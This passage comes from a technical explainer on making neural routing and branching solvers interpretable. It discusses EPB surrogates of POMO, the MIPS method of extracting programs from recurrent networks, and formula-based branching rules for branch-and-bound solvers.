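The gaps are relative to the routes of strong classical solvers, and the CVRP edit used different rules suited to deliveries. On the TSP maps, the edited surrogate left an average of 40.6 cities for the return, up from 15.4 before the edit and close to the 42.1 in LKH's tours. The improvement therefore came from the intended change in behaviour. Duan and colleagues also added the same rules directly to POMO's scores, but the edited surrogate did better.

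These edits make the surrogate a more useful solver, but we learn less from them about POMO. POMO also does badly on diagonal bands, perhaps for the same reason, but we would have to examine its own tours to find out. Much of the improvement also comes from the researchers' knowledge of what a good tour on a band looks like, not from anything they extracted from the network.

### When the surrogate outperforms the network

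On 500-city maps, the POMO surrogate's greedy tours average 18.85 in length, 15% shorter than the 22.18 of POMO, the network it imitates. On delivery problems with 500 customers, its tours are about 14% shorter than POMO's. The surrogate is still not a strong solver at this size, since LEHD's tours average 16.82 on the 500-city maps.

However, the surrogate fails as an explanation of POMO on these maps, because it would produce the same tours if it followed the same procedure. Duan and colleagues suggest that POMO has learned patterns that work only for maps of a particular size and that short explicit programs cannot easily copy. If so, the surrogate leaves out the part of POMO's procedure that an engineer needs to understand to know why POMO's routes get so much worse on large maps.

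The 500-city result also weakens the evidence from the 100-city maps, because the surrogate and POMO may have followed different procedures there too and happened to make the same choices at most steps. We could look for such differences by checking whether the surrogate's tours tend to run clockwise, as POMO's do.

Duan and colleagues accept this limit and say that their surrogates explain the network's behaviour, not its internal reasoning. This may not matter to a company willing to deploy the surrogate, because the programs then describe part of the system that plans the routes. If the company keeps using POMO, the programs are hypotheses about how POMO works.

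### Extracting a program from the hidden states

An earlier method took its programs from inside the network. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, studied recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a hidden state from each item to the next. Their method, MIPS, works automatically:

1. Find a very small network that performs the task perfectly on test data.
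2. Simplify its weights without reducing its accuracy.
3. Group the hidden states into clusters and label each cluster with bits or whole numbers.
4. List which state follows from each combination of state and input, and find a short formula that fits the list.
5. Write the formulas as a Python program.

In a network trained to add binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which can be represented by two bits. MIPS identified one bit as the current digit of the answer and the other as the carry. The extracted program computes both from the two input digits and the old carry. The answer's digit is 1 if an odd number of these three bits are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two are. For 1 + 1 with no carry, the program writes 0 and carries 1, following the usual method of adding by hand. Michaud and colleagues used a verification tool to prove that the program adds any two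 binary numbers correctly.

This program is much better evidence of mechanism than an EPB surrogate, because each of its variables corresponds to something in the network's hidden state. The correspondence is not unique, since four clusters can be assigned two-bit labels in 24 ways, and MIPS keeps whichever labelling gives the shortest program.

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 from examples but failed 13 that MIPS solved. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the comparison is mainly of historical interest. The benchmark included only tasks that a network had learned perfectly, so MIPS failed to extract a correct program from nearly half of the successful networks. One of these tasks was to report the largest number seen so far, the scan from an earlier example.

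Michaud and colleagues found two main causes of failure. Noise sometimes put wrong entries in the list of states, and some networks stored information in continuous quantities that do not form clusters. The second cause would be a serious obstacle for routing solvers, because coordinates and distances are continuous. The researchers left transformers, continuous values and larger networks to future work. When Palumbo and colleagues described the 2-SAT transformer a year later, they still interpreted much of it by hand. EPB can handle much larger routing networks because it imitates only their outputs, but its programs are therefore not linked to the networks' internal states.

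### One-line rules for exact solvers

A readable rule can also make the neural network unnecessary. In *Rethinking Branching on Exact Combinatorial Optimization Solver*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for such rules to use in branch and bound, the method most exact solvers use. In the earlier knapsack example, the relaxed problem took all of X and Y and half of Z. A solver cannot pack half an item, so it splits the problem into two versions, one without Z and one with it. The version without Z gives a valid selection worth €27. The version with Z has a relaxed value of €30, so the solver must split it again before it can rule out a selection worth more than €27.

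Large problems usually have many variables with fractional values, and the choice of which one to split, called branching, strongly affects solving time. The strong branching rule tests the candidates before choosing one. It produces small search trees but requires a lot of computation, so researchers had trained graph neural networks to imitate it.

Kuang and colleagues searched for a branching formula by having a neural network propose expressions. These combine 91 features of the problem and the solver's current state with a few constants, using operations such as addition, multiplication and logarithms. The network's reward is the proportion of cases in which the expression picks a variable that strong branching rates highest. The final rule is a one-line formula. The search needed only ten training problems, and the rules, running on one CPU core, performed comparably to neural networks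 on GPUs.

The imitation does not have to be close. In preliminary tests on one type of problem, small neural networks made the same choice as strong branching only about 43% of the time, and a linear model did so 39.6% of the time. A poor branching choice slows an exact solver, but the solver still finds the best solution if it runs to completion. In a solver such as POMO, however, a poor choice stays in the route.

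These formulas do not explain a trained network, because they were made to imitate strong branching, a rule that people wrote. The solver uses the formulas themselves, so no hidden procedure is left to explain. A researcher may still need to work out why they perform well.

*Deep Symbolic Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) later applied the same idea to node selection, the choice of which subproblem to solve next. *Towards General Algorithm Discovery for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) learned rules directly from a graph of the problem. This reduces the errors that build up when researchers repeatedly distil a graph network into formulas. The paper reports that its rules outperformed both human-designed and learned alternatives on ordinary processors.

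More recent methods use language models to write the branching rules, as EPB does for routing. *LLM4Branch* (2026) criticizes reliance on computationally intensive examples from an expert rule and instead searches for programs that improve the solver's overall performance. *BiFE* (2026) uses a language model to evolve branching rules that run without a graphics processor.
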